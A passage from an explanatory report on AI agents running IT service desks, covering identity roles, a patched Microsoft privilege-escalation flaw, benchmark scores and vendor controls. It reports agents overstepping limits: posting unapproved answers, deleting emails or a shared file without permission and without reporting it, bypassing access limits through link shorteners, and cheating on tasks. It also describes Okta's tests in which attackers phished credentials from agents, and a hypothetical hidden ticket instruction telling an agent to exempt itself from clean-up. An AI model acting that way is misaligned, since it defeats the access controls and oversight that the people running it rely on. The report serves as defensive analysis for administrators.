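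Individual accounts also let a company review each agent's rights. Microsoft bars agents from the most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, which controls the whole directory, and User Administrator, which can reset passwords. It calls the remaining roles "lower privileged", but its June 2026 list includes the administrator roles for Exchange and SharePoint, its email and document systems.

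These limits are a poor fit for a service desk. An agent with the SharePoint role could probably open the budget folder to anyone, but an agent cannot have the standard role for resetting ordinary employees' passwords, even if that is all it does. The company could have a separate program carry out the resets, or give the agent the rights of the staff member using it. It might also be tempted to run the agent from an ordinary application account, which would avoid the limits entirely. Microsoft warns of a similar danger, that switching off all agent identities may push teams towards less transparent accounts. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, companies have been able to give agents custom roles since June, and these could be narrower than the standard ones.

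The third improvement is accountability. Microsoft requires every new agent identity to have a sponsor, who is responsible for its purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. An owner, who handles the technical side, is optional. A sponsor can switch an agent off but cannot change its settings, so the head of the service desk could be a sponsor without becoming a technical administrator.

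Entra can check that an agent has a sponsor, but not that the sponsor monitors it. An employee who creates an agent without naming a sponsor generally becomes its sponsor automatically. The sponsor can also be a group, and each member may then assume that another is monitoring the agent. When a program by itself creates an agent, the program specifies the sponsor.

### A role that reached too far

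Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for people who manage agents' accounts, and described it as covering only agents. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026), by Silverfort, which sells identity security software, reports that someone with only this role could take control of almost any application's service principal in the same directory and then use that application's rights. In a demonstration of this privilege escalation, a test user took over an account with the Global Administrator role, which gave them control of the directory.

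Silverfort thinks the flaw arose because agents and applications share a type of account. The role is meant to let its holder decide who owns an agent's account, and Entra apparently failed to limit that power to agents. Only Microsoft can confirm this explanation, but another of Silverfort's tests supports it. Entra blocked a similar attempt on the separate record that defines an application, which suggests that the problem lay in the shared account type.

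The researchers identified the flaw on February 24 and reported it to Microsoft on March 1. Microsoft confirmed it on March 26. By April 4 Silverfort could no longer reproduce it, and on April 9 Microsoft confirmed that the fix had reached all its cloud environments. Customers did not have to install anything. Silverfort published the finding on April 23. Microsoft paid the researchers a reward.

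Some companies may have given out the role too freely. Microsoft's documentation labelled it as privileged, but Silverfort noticed that the screen where administrators assign roles did not. Microsoft agreed to correct this. An administrator who saw no warning and read that the role covered only agents could reasonably have given it to a junior colleague on the AI team.

### How many companies were exposed

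About 99% of the customer directories that Silverfort examined contained at least one privileged service principal, an account worth taking over. Fewer were at immediate risk, because an attacker first needed the Agent ID Administrator role or control of an account that had it. The role was new, and Silverfort found that few companies were using it. No attack using the flaw appears to have been publicly reported.

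Silverfort's customers may not be typical, and the company benefits when people worry about identity security. The 99% figure is still believable, because almost any organisation that automates its administration needs at least one powerful application account. Silverfort's other figures are more useful for judging how the risk might have grown. Just over half of the directories contained agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100, enough to make a dedicated administrator useful.

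The number of agents has probably risen a great deal since then. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for overseeing agents, since the product launched in May. According to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, every new agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio now gets an Entra agent identity, and customers cannot opt out. If Silverfort had found the flaw a year later, many more companies might have had someone in the role.

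### The role is still powerful

Even with the flaw repaired, the Agent ID Administrator role deserves the same scrutiny as other administrator roles. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* explains that someone with the role can add and remove the owners of agents. Owners can change how an agent logs in. An Agent ID Administrator could therefore take control of an agent and do whatever it can do. If a service desk agent can add readers to the budget folder, the administrator can, in effect, do so too, even if company policy gives them no access to financial records.

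A company should know who holds the role, limit it to a few people and regularly review whether they still need it. The reviewer should not be an agent's sponsor, because the administrators under review can replace sponsors. Administrators also should not approve the rights of the agents they manage, because one person could then create an agent, choose who is accountable for it and grant it access.

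Silverfort recommends alerts for changes to the ownership or login credentials of service principals, particularly those with privileged access. Administrators routinely make such changes, so an alert is useful only if it shows who made the change and what kind of account it affected. Entra had no built-in warning when a role was used outside its intended scope. A company that assigned the role before April 9 and still has its logs could search them for changes to accounts that don't belong to agents.

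Agents can also hold some of this power. Microsoft's June list of roles that agents may have includes AI Administrator but not Agent ID Administrator. *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs* (Bradley, 2026) names AI Administrator as one of three roles that can configure Entra's clean-up policy and exempt accounts from it. In principle, a company could therefore give an agent the power to exempt itself, though an agent that answers requests does not need this role. If the agent also read tickets, somebody might hide an instruction in one telling it to exempt itself.

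Some agents can also create accounts for other agents. Microsoft used to grant that permission automatically to agents' blueprints. From November 4, 2026, administrators have to grant it explicitly (Nair, 2026, *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation*). The restriction is useful because a deceived agent with the permission might create an account that nobody on the service desk knows about.

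On the same date, however, Microsoft began letting ordinary employees register blueprints by default. Registering a blueprint does not by itself give an agent access to the company's data, since administrators still have to approve any permission that lets an agent act without a user. The change is more likely to increase the number of forgotten agents, which a company can avoid by switching the setting off.

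### Microsoft's advice on reviews and expiry

Microsoft describes Entra Agent ID as generally available, and the release note *General Availability* (2026) dates this to April 2026, the month of the repair. Some of the tools for reviewing agents' access are still in preview, so companies can use agent identities in normal operation but have to rely partly on unfinished tools to control them.

Microsoft advises companies to give agents access through packages of rights with an end date. The sponsor gets a warning before a package expires and can request an extension, which needs new approval. If nobody requests one, the agent loses the access. This is safer than relying on reviews alone, because an agent may keep rights it no longer needs if its sponsor ignores a review. However, a service desk agent may suddenly stop granting folder access because its sponsor was on holiday. Agents can request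 packages for themselves, so the approver should be a person who understands what the rights allow.

Even a few months may be too long to hold the most powerful rights. On November 17, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that lets agents use its system for temporary administrator access. Employees can already use the system to activate a role only when a task requires it, which would also suit people who hold the Agent ID Administrator role.

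Microsoft makes sponsors accountable for access reviews. If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra passes the role to that person's manager. The manager may know nothing about the agent, so the handover would be a good time for an extra review. Policies in preview can also require companies to reconfirm periodically that they need an agent and to give it a minimum number of sponsors.

The clean-up policy that Bradley describes is free to all customers, but an administrator has to turn it on. It notifies an agent's owners and sponsors after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455. Companies can't change these periods, but they can exempt agents that run only once a year. The policy is in preview and Microsoft doesn't recommend it for production use, but Bradley recommends turning it on after checking for seasonal agents and agents without owners. That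 seems sensible, since companies have a year to restore a disabled agent they still need. The policy doesn't address active agents with too many rights. Deleting an agent also leaves its employee-like account in the directory, which can no longer log in but has to be removed by hand.

Conditional Access, Entra's set of login rules, can block agents that look risky. But according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, rules for an agent's own account don't apply when the agent acts on a user's behalf, because Entra applies the user's rules instead. A blocked agent might therefore still read files on behalf of the finance director. If a company suspects that an attacker has taken over an agent, disabling the agent's identity is safer than relying on these rules, because Entra then stops issuing the credentials the agent needs to reach other systems.

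## Agent errors without an attacker

The failures described so far required an attacker, or a researcher playing one. Agents can also cause harm while helping an honest employee. The public evidence for this is mainly one incident at Meta and a growing number of tests in simulated companies.

### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026, a few weeks before the Instagram takeovers, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. Only the engineer should have seen the answer, but the agent posted it on the forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and an employee who followed it exposed company and user data to colleagues who were not authorised to see it. The Information first reported the incident, citing internal messages and an incident report.

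The data stayed open for almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and for more than two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its internal scale. It said that "no user data was mishandled", but the statement doesn't explain how Meta established this.

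Some accounts do not clearly separate what the agent did from what the employee did. The OECD's AI-generated database entry *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* describes AI systems "autonomously acting without authorization" and causing the breach, which could give the impression that the agent changed access rights itself. Meta's spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the agent only posted an answer. The employee who followed its advice exposed the data. The entry also calls the agent "Meta's OpenClaw", but Clayton described it only as similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform.

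Clayton added that a human could have given the same advice. This is true of the advice itself, since people often post wrong answers on company forums. A footer also identified the answer as coming from a bot, and the employee acknowledged this in the thread.

But Clayton's comparison leaves out how the answer reached the forum. The engineer had asked for an analysis, and it is unclear whether they meant to post it. The Verge objects that a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it. The agent removed that opportunity, though nobody can know whether this engineer would have used it. The footer doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reader who knows that a bot wrote an answer may still assume that the colleague using the bot has checked it.

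Clayton also said that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better" or made other checks. This defence would be weak on a service desk, because people ask for help there when they don't know better. If an agent gives an employee the wrong instructions for sharing a folder, the employee has little chance of noticing.

Narrower access to data would not have prevented the incident. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". If supervised execution had covered posting, the engineer could have stopped the answer. Requiring a second person's approval might also have stopped the change that exposed the data.

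The Verge also describes a case from the previous month in which access rights mattered more. A Meta employee asked an OpenClaw agent to sort through her inbox, and it deleted emails without her permission. Without the right to delete, the agent could still have sorted the emails badly, but it could not have deleted them.

### Scores on simulated service desks

One incident can't show how often agents make mistakes, so researchers try to measure this by giving agents tasks in copies of business software filled with invented data. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from ServiceNow, tested 14 models on 1,150 tasks in eight areas, including ITSM, personnel and email. The ITSM tasks cover incidents and their underlying causes, changes, help articles and user accounts, according to *StarHarness* (2026), a later study that used 103 of them.

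An agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every check experts wrote for that task, about five on average. The agent can choose its own steps, and after it finishes, ordinary code inspects the database to see whether it reached the goal, kept the records consistent, followed the company's rules and changed nothing else.

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of the tasks. The best score on ITSM tasks was 28.5%, by Gemini 3 Flash, which was lower than the best score in any other area. The average for the commercial models fell from about 35% on four-step tasks to under 20% on sixteen-step tasks.

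Malay and colleagues attribute most failures to poor planning, since models did much better when given a plan written by an expert. This explanation fits ITSM less well than other areas. With an expert's plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 17% to 56% on customer service tasks, but only from 18% to 33% on ITSM tasks.

Thirty of the tasks were impossible, for instance because a policy forbade the request or the agent lacked a necessary tool. The right response was to decline and leave the system unchanged. GPT-5.2 on a low-effort setting did this most often, 53.9% of the time. But it completed only 6.7% of the ITSM tasks, so part of its success at declining may come from doing little in general. With only 30 impossible tasks, small differences between models mean little.

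These models date from 2025, and newer ones do better. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 led with 51% in the company's *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), published on July 8. In early December it still led the company's ranking, *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, with 51.1%, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 50.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company has run at least at low and medium effort, isn't in the top three.

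The top score has barely moved in five months, though models improved quickly at many other things in that time. The remaining tasks may be unusually hard, or some may have faulty checks that no model can pass, but the published results don't show which explanation is right.

ITSM was still one of the two hardest areas in July, with a score of 28%, compared with 58% for email. Artificial Analysis doesn't say whether these are average or best scores, so the ITSM figure can't be compared directly with the 28.5% from March.

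In July, Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks but completed only 51% of the tasks, so many of the tasks it failed were partly done. On a service desk, a partly done task can be worse than a refusal, because the ticket looks finished and nobody has a reason to reopen it.

In one published example, an agent preparing for an audit has to create a folder, give two outside auditors access until February 28, and mark two incidents as resolved without closing them. An agent that closes the incidents scores zero. The checks that Artificial Analysis lists for this task don't include the end date for the auditors' access, so an agent that gave them permanent access could apparently pass. Most security teams would consider that a more serious mistake than closing an incident too early.

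The example supports a complaint by Atomicwork, which sells service desk software and has built a rival benchmark. Its *Introducing ITSMBench* says that agents can pass ServiceNow's tasks while leaving much of the work unfinished. Atomicwork's benchmark has 89 tasks, each with 10 to 30 checks, in a simulated company with 42 applications. It leaves out questions that an agent can answer from a help article and focuses on requests and faults that require action in several systems.

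In Atomicwork's results, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 46.1% of the tasks, and Grok 4.5 completed 45.4%. Atomicwork doesn't date the results, but Grok 4.5 came out around July 2026, so they can't be much older than that. Of the 89 tasks, 73 were solved at least once by at least one model. Current models can therefore handle most of these tickets some of the time, but the service desk can't tell in advance which attempt will succeed, so this is a weak basis for autonomous execution.

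Atomicwork found that agents often treat the requester's description as the diagnosis. In its sample task, a finance employee opens what she thinks is an invoice and her computer raises a malware alert. She reports that the machine feels fine now and wants the alert closed. An agent that accepts her account may close the ticket and leave the malware running.

Some of the other agents switched off things that other systems still depended on, while others worked out the right fix but left a note instead of carrying it out. Telling agents to be more careful may therefore reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. For a service desk, the second is usually less harmful, as long as someone reads the note.

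### Permitted changes with hidden effects

Some mistakes are hard to see even for an agent that checks its work. Large companies program their ticketing platforms to update records automatically, so a change to one record can alter another that the agent never touched. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents cope with this on a ServiceNow test system with 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 smaller rules.

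In their main example, company policy forbids employees from holding devices that require a higher security clearance than they have. An employee already has three devices, and the agent has to assign two more. The clearance levels match, so both assignments appear to follow the policy. But an automatic rule lowers an employee's clearance by one level when they hold more than three devices. The fourth device triggers this rule, leaving the employee with equipment above their clearance, which another rule then takes away. The agent receives only messages confirming that its assignments succeeded.

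Similarly, suppose the agent adds the marketing employee to the group that can read the budget folder, and an old rule gives everyone in that group access to the payroll application. The agent would have made a single approved change, and its own record would show nothing wrong.

In most of the benchmark's 234 tasks, the model must predict the effects of an action or identify a broken rule. Only 50 require an agent to carry out work. Gupta and colleagues scored these 50 in two ways, once for reaching the goal and once for reaching it without breaking any stated constraints. In results from early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal most often, in 38% of tasks. When a broken constraint counted as failure, its score fell to 6%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score by that measure, at 8%, or four tasks.

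These scores understate what agents can do now, because all four models came out in 2025 and nobody appears to have published results for later ones. The researchers also chose rules and tasks that would conflict, so the drop is probably steeper than it would be in ordinary use. But better models won't remove the underlying difficulty, because an agent can't deduce a rule that it has no way to look up.

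Gupta and colleagues also showed the agents a log of every database change that followed each action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reached the goal in 58% of tasks, and in 30% of tasks it did so without breaking a constraint. The better information clearly helped, but the model still broke a constraint in almost half of the tasks where it reached the goal.

However, giving agents this log can slow the system down, and reading it often requires higher access rights, which conflicts with least privilege. A company could instead have an ordinary program read the log after each action and alert staff if anything changed that the agent had not been asked to change. The agent would need no extra rights, but any damage would already have happened by the time staff saw the alert.

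Agents also break rules that they can read. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) tested three agents that worked through web pages and had to follow written policies. The best agent completed 34% of its tasks, and the three agents followed the policies in fewer than two-thirds of the tasks they completed. The share of tasks completed within the rules fell from 18.2% to 7.1% as the number of policies rose above five. All three agents used GPT-4o, which is long out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

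The kinds of mistakes agents make have changed less than their error rates. Malay and colleagues also found in 2026 that models did worst on checks of permissions and procedure. In the older test, 70% of the violations consisted of acting without the user's consent or departing from the instructions, the kind of mistake Meta's agent made when it posted its answer.

### Working around restrictions

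An agent that runs into a limit should normally stop and report it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases where Claude models kept going. They got around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

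Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company was still worried enough to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The cases perhaps most relevant to a service desk are less dramatic. Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for opening web pages. The limits evidently blocked one route to a page but not another.

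Service desk agents often have several tools that can produce the same result. Suppose a marketing employee asks for access to a budget folder, and the agent cannot add her until the finance director approves. If the agent can also read the folder and send email, it could email her the budget spreadsheet without that approval, with each tool working as intended. An agent that could add readers to the folder but not read its files could not do this.

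How often agents take such shortcuts depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports higher rates on the same test for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

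Cheating in this test includes fooling the scoring system, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in shared storage, a task an IT department could easily assign. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

The differences among the best models are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

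A model that scores well on completing tasks may still cheat often. Gemini Flash models are close to the top of the EnterpriseOps-Gym ranking, and Grok 4.5 nearly won Atomicwork's test, yet later versions from both families had the two highest cheating rates. This is only a warning, because the versions differ, but a company that chose a model by its completion score alone could end up with one that often cheats. A low cheating rate also doesn't guarantee resistance to attackers. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models cheated less. A company therefore needs to compare models on task completion, cheating and resistance to attackers.

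### What simulations leave out

These scores probably make agents look more error-prone than they would be on a live service desk. Benchmark designers look for difficult tasks, and Atomicwork requires each of its tasks to contain a trap that a careful reader could still miss. A real queue contains many locked accounts and forgotten passwords, which agents probably handle much better. Vendors' resolution rates can make agents look more reliable than they are, because they can count wrong answers as resolutions.

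In other ways the simulations are too easy. EnterpriseOps-Gym normally gives an agent only the tools it needs for the task. This may not matter much, since Malay and colleagues found that adding up to 15 unnecessary tools made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Atomicwork makes agents find their own tools and considers this a separate skill that varies between models. Real companies also have outdated help articles and unwritten rules, and a simulation can only include the ones its designers thought of.

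The headline scores compare models with each other but not with service desk staff, who also misread tickets and miss hidden rules. An agent that completes half of these tasks might be much worse than an experienced technician or about as good as a new one. Experts had to show that the tasks were solvable, but an expert designing a task has more time than a technician handling a ticket and knows where the trap is.

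The scores also don't measure how much harm a failure does. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, putting the wrong label on a help article counts as the same failure as giving someone the wrong access rights. A company could accept many mislabeled articles but very few errors in access rights. It would need to know what the agent did in the tasks it failed, which a single percentage doesn't show.

Simulations that grade only the final state of a database also miss what people do afterwards. Staff might notice a wrong change within minutes, or they might trust it and build on it. Meta's incident would have looked minor in such a test, because the agent left only a forum post that it should not have published, and the data was exposed later, when somebody believed the post.

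Reports from real use fill this gap only partly. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about agents, taken from public posts. A language model classified 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and rated 3.4% as severe. The complaints are unverified and don't come specifically from service desks. They also can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because people rarely post about agents that work correctly.

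A company can get a better estimate for its own desk by replaying old tickets in a copy of its ticketing platform, with its automatic rules switched on, and comparing every record the agent changes with what staff changed at the time. This would reveal many hidden effects before they reach real accounts. The copy has to include the identity provider and the document store, or the test will miss the changes that matter most for access. The test is also limited because most of the old tickets are ones that staff managed to solve.

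## What vendors tell customers to configure

A company whose agent fails such a test can wait for a better model or restrict what the agent can do. Vendors publish guidance for the administrators who set these restrictions. ServiceNow and Atlassian write mainly about agents on their own platforms, while Okta, an identity provider, covers agents from any vendor. Okta has also tested how far companies can trust the model itself to protect passwords.

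### Okta's tests

*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) reports tests run at Okta to see whether agents would give up passwords and access tokens, which let a program use an account without a password. The tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, with several language models. In the most striking test, an agent that only had to fill in a web form typed every credential it held into the email field. The agent ran on a model designed to work without the usual safety limits, so the result is weak evidence about commercial products.

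Agents on models with guardrails failed too. One agent, playing a help desk administrator and running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, fetched a Wi-Fi password and sent it to an attacker. Another, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept an access token out of the chat at first, but the attacker could erase its memory of the conversation and eventually got the token. In another test, an agent handed over a token and then warned that this was unsafe.

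The attacks on the two Claude agents assumed that a criminal already controlled the chat account the owner used to give orders, and that the owner had given the agent wide access to a computer. Kirk and Daly describe individual tests, which show that guardrails can fail, but they do not report how often the attacks succeeded. Anthropic has since released newer models.

Okta advises companies to limit what an agent can reach, because "Agents can't expose secrets they were never given." Okta has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells systems that impose such limits, but the reasoning is hard to dispute. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who does not sell such systems, gives similar advice.

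### Which tools may run without confirmation

ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent*, updated in September 2026, still suggests supervised execution for agents that can perform "sensitive or critical actions". But administrators can choose autonomous execution even for a tool that deletes records, according to ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent*.

When developers build ServiceNow agents in code, new tools default to "copilot" mode. But ServiceNow's sample agent has all three of its tools set to "autopilot", including one that saves records, so a developer who copies the sample gets autopilot instead of the default.

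Another sample agent, in ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide*, has a written instruction never to modify anything without the user's approval. The instruction hardly matters because the agent's tools can only look up incidents and search the web. If someone later added an editing tool set to autopilot, the instruction might be the only safeguard against an unapproved change.

Agents can also skip checks that apply to staff. A ServiceNow form can require certain fields before a person saves a record, but ServiceNow applies those requirements to agents' changes only if an administrator turns the checks on.

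Atlassian's *Rovo agent permissions and governance* describes two ways to limit an agent, through its instructions or through its tools, but doesn't rank them. Removing the editing tool is a much firmer limit than instructing the agent not to edit. Rovo may also ask for confirmation before it edits. Bolton (2025), in *Rovo*, a post on Atlassian's forum, complained that an agent required confirmation before adding a label to a ticket and that nobody could find a way to turn this off. This is one customer's report from over a year ago, and PromptArmor's later attack extracted data without any approval.

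Atlassian has firmer controls for outside agents that connect to its products. *Supported tools*, updated in November 2026, sorts the tools into groups such as read, write, search and delete. Administrators can switch these permissions off for the whole organisation, so a company could let outside agents read tickets but not change them.

Okta asks for approval earlier, when an agent first connects to an application. People can approve that access through "managed consent flows", according to Okta's April 2026 datasheet (Okta, 2026). Its Agent Gateway, a checkpoint between agents and the tools they use, then compares each tool call with company policy. Okta's *Fewer tools, fewer tokens* argues that an agent shouldn't even know about tools it isn't allowed to use. These checks can establish that an agent is allowed to add people to the budget folder, but not that it has picked the right person,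 so a company would still want someone to confirm the change.

### Whose rights the agent uses

ServiceNow and Atlassian both use delegated authority by default. According to Atlassian's *Manage agents in your organization*, administrators can also give an agent its own roles and group memberships, and can choose a set that every new agent receives automatically. This saves work, but a broad set would give new agents rights that nobody had considered for their task.

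The two companies differ more on who may create and start agents. Atlassian lets everyone in an organisation create agents by default, and their colleagues can use them. Delegation makes this less dangerous, since an agent can't do more than the person using it. But when an administrator tries an intern's agent, it follows the intern's instructions with the administrator's rights. Customers can restrict agent creation to administrators or to up to ten groups.

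Restricting who may use an agent is more awkward. Atlassian doesn't support limits by team, so the owner has to add people one at a time and make each of them an editor or a manager of the agent. A service desk that wants to reserve an agent for its ten staff therefore has to let all ten rewrite the agent's instructions.

ServiceNow's block on starting agents without an explicit rule is stricter, but it applies automatically only to newly activated systems. Customers who upgrade from earlier releases, and who probably have the most old agents, keep the looser setting unless their administrators opt in.

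According to Okta's *Add AI agents manually*, an agent can act for a user only while that user is signed in to a linked application. Administrators can also let programs and other agents call it with no user involved. When they connect two agents this way, they can grant every available permission or, in keeping with least privilege, only selected ones. Okta does not require an owner at registration but recommends at least two, whereas Microsoft requires a sponsor for each new agent identity.

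### What the agent may read

Delegated authority and ServiceNow's list of inheritable roles limit which records an agent can read, but not who wrote the text in them. ServiceNow's injection filter offers some protection against malicious text, but it is off by default for outside tools that agents reach through MCP. This default seems wrong because those tools can bring in text from other companies' systems.

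Atlassian's *Rovo out-of-the-box third-party MCP agents usage guidelines* makes customers responsible for reviewing an outside server's content and working out which compliance rules apply. The content may change after a customer has reviewed it.

Okta's gateway keeps credentials out of the agent's reach and obtains a short-lived one when the agent uses a tool. This would have helped in Kirk and Daly's tests, since an agent can't reveal a stored password it never had. But it wouldn't stop an agent from leaking a document it was allowed to open.

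### What the logs keep

All three vendors record some agent activity by default, but they keep the records for very different periods. ServiceNow keeps its records of tool use for 13 months, and Okta keeps its System Log, which includes agent events, for 90 days. Companies that need a longer record can send the log to Amazon EventBridge or Splunk Cloud, as Okta's *Log streaming* explains, but they have to set this up before the old entries expire.

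Atlassian keeps prompts to its own agents, and their responses, for 30 days, for safety and security purposes. Customers may not be able to see these records. If a company took as long to notice misuse as Meta did, the earliest conversations would already have been deleted.

Atlassian also has an audit log for administrators, which records when agents are created, changed or deleted and what they do through automation rules. Atlassian says this "keeps humans in the loop", but the log only lets people find out afterwards what happened, when it is too late to prevent it.

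### How to stop an agent

*Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that ServiceNow wants to be the "kill switch" for agents. It opens with a case at a real company where an agent gained elevated permissions and carried out a deletion in nine seconds.

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a feature for catching agents that run repeatedly by mistake. Some agents start automatically when a ticket meets a condition, and a badly written condition can start the same agent on the same ticket many times, at the customer's expense. Once a day, the kill switch checks for conditions that have done this five times on each of 25 records within 24 hours. By default, it only sends warning emails. If an administrator selects "enforce", it switches the condition off on the third consecutive day it detects the problem.

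An agent that needs nine seconds would have finished long before that, and one that damaged each record only once would never trigger it. ServiceNow's release notes also describe the feature as disabling agents "automatically", but it does so only after a customer changes the default. A separate loop check works faster, though it also detects repetition rather than harm. It blocks further matching runs after five updates to a record, or 50 runs that create records, within 15 minutes. Lichtenberg's "kill switch" may refer to something broader, since administrators can also deactivate agents by hand in ServiceNow's AI Control Tower.

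Okta tells customers that its kill switch for agents is manual. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. Tokens the agent already holds keep working until they expire or someone revokes them. Okta advises companies that need a faster response to set up their own alerts and a written procedure.

Okta says that deactivating an agent that connects through Agent Gateway also blocks its unexpired tokens. This is an improvement, but customers still had to request access to a research release when Okta (2026) announced the gateway's features in July. Deleting an agent in Okta doesn't delete it from the product used to build it, so any access that bypasses Okta could remain.

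On Atlassian's platform, an agent's managers can delete it, and administrators can remove it from groups. These controls are manual, so somebody has to notice a problem before using them. A company should therefore decide in advance who may stop an agent at night, and practise stopping one.

### Who answers for an agent's actions

ServiceNow advertises an "Autonomous Workforce" of AI specialists and promises "You get the result without managing the work." It also sells autonomy as a feature of Prime, its top licence tier, according to its *New features and products in Australia*. Its guidance on supervision, however, asks customers to manage some of the work. The advertising and the guidance are compatible if agents act alone only on harmless tasks, but every supervised tool reduces the promised saving.

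The contract documents put much of the responsibility on customers. One ServiceNow policy makes them "solely responsible" for including sufficient safety features in systems they develop with its advanced AI products. The policy applies to restricted and self-hosted customers, and the clause follows a passage about uses such as aviation and medicine, so it doesn't settle who is liable for a wrong password reset on ServiceNow's cloud. For a consulting service on agents, ServiceNow (2026) makes the customer solely responsible for carrying out its advice and says the advice doesn't guarantee legal compliance.

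An archived version of Atlassian's terms, which took effect in October 2025, confines the customer's remedies for "output", and Atlassian's entire liability for it, to a single section whose limits include a figure of $1 million (Atlassian, 2025). The terms define output as content that Atlassian's AI generates and returns to the customer or a user. That definition covers a wrong answer, but it less clearly covers an action, such as changing a group's members or sending data to an outside website.

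Older Atlassian product terms (2024) describe agents as features that users "may direct to take certain actions". That wording fits an employee asking Rovo to edit a ticket, but it fits Varonis's attack poorly, since the employee only clicked a link and the attacker wrote the instructions.

Some of this division of responsibility is reasonable, since customers decide what to connect and which tools to supervise. It is harder to defend when the vendor chose an unsafe default or, as with BodySnatcher, shipped the faulty identity check. Clorox could sue Cognizant over what Cognizant's staff allegedly did. A company that runs its own agent has no contractor to sue, and the agent's vendor could point to any safeguard the company switched off.

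### Conflicting advice and locked-out employees

The vendors agree on least privilege and on keeping records. They disagree mainly about where to set limits on an agent. Okta's Kirk and Daly want them in the access system, while Atlassian treats written instructions as acceptable and ServiceNow's samples rely on such instructions for approval. Okta has the better case where security is affected. Instructions are useful for telling an agent how to do permitted work, such as which questions to ask before it orders a laptop, because a failure there does little damage.

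Most of this guidance covers what an agent may do after someone has logged in, so it is least useful for account recovery. Okta's rule that an agent acts only for a signed-in user is sensible, but an employee who has lost every login device can't sign in. An agent that helps them has to work without their login, and their identity has to be established another way.

ServiceNow lets administrators set the identification and authentication factors that callers need before they reach a voice agent, according to its *Highlights for all Australia features and products*. ServiceNow's voice agents also can't use the standard tool for creating, updating and deleting records. This limits what an impostor can do by phone, although the agents might still make changes through other tools.

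The company still has to choose the authentication factors, which is the hard part. HC3's advice for human help desks also applies here, and verifying the employee's identity in person or through their supervisor works even if they have lost their phone. A company could keep the reset tool in supervised mode and have staff make that check before confirming the reset. This takes staff time, which the company probably bought the agent to save.

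## What regulators require of banks, insurers and hospitals

The law requires banks, insurers and hospitals to adopt some of the restrictions on agents that vendors recommend but most companies are free to ignore. Three sets of rules matter most for their service desks: New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and the Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health data. None mentions language models, but all three regulate accounts, access rights and records, so they apply whether a person or an agent handles the request.

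### The versions in force

New York's Part 500 regulation covers companies that operate under the state's banking, insurance and financial services laws. The regulation's latest major revision, the Second Amendment, dates from November 1, 2023, according to the law firm Carter Ledyard. Companies had up to two years to comply with some parts. The last deadline passed on November 1, 2025, so the regulator can now enforce the whole regulation, according to *PAM at the center of 23 NYCRR Part 500 compliance* (2026) by Delinea, which sells access-control software.

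DORA has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. The act is fairly general. The detail is in a technical standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774*, whose current consolidated version dates from June 25, 2024. Firms may take their size and risks into account when they apply the standard, and some small firms follow a simpler set of rules.

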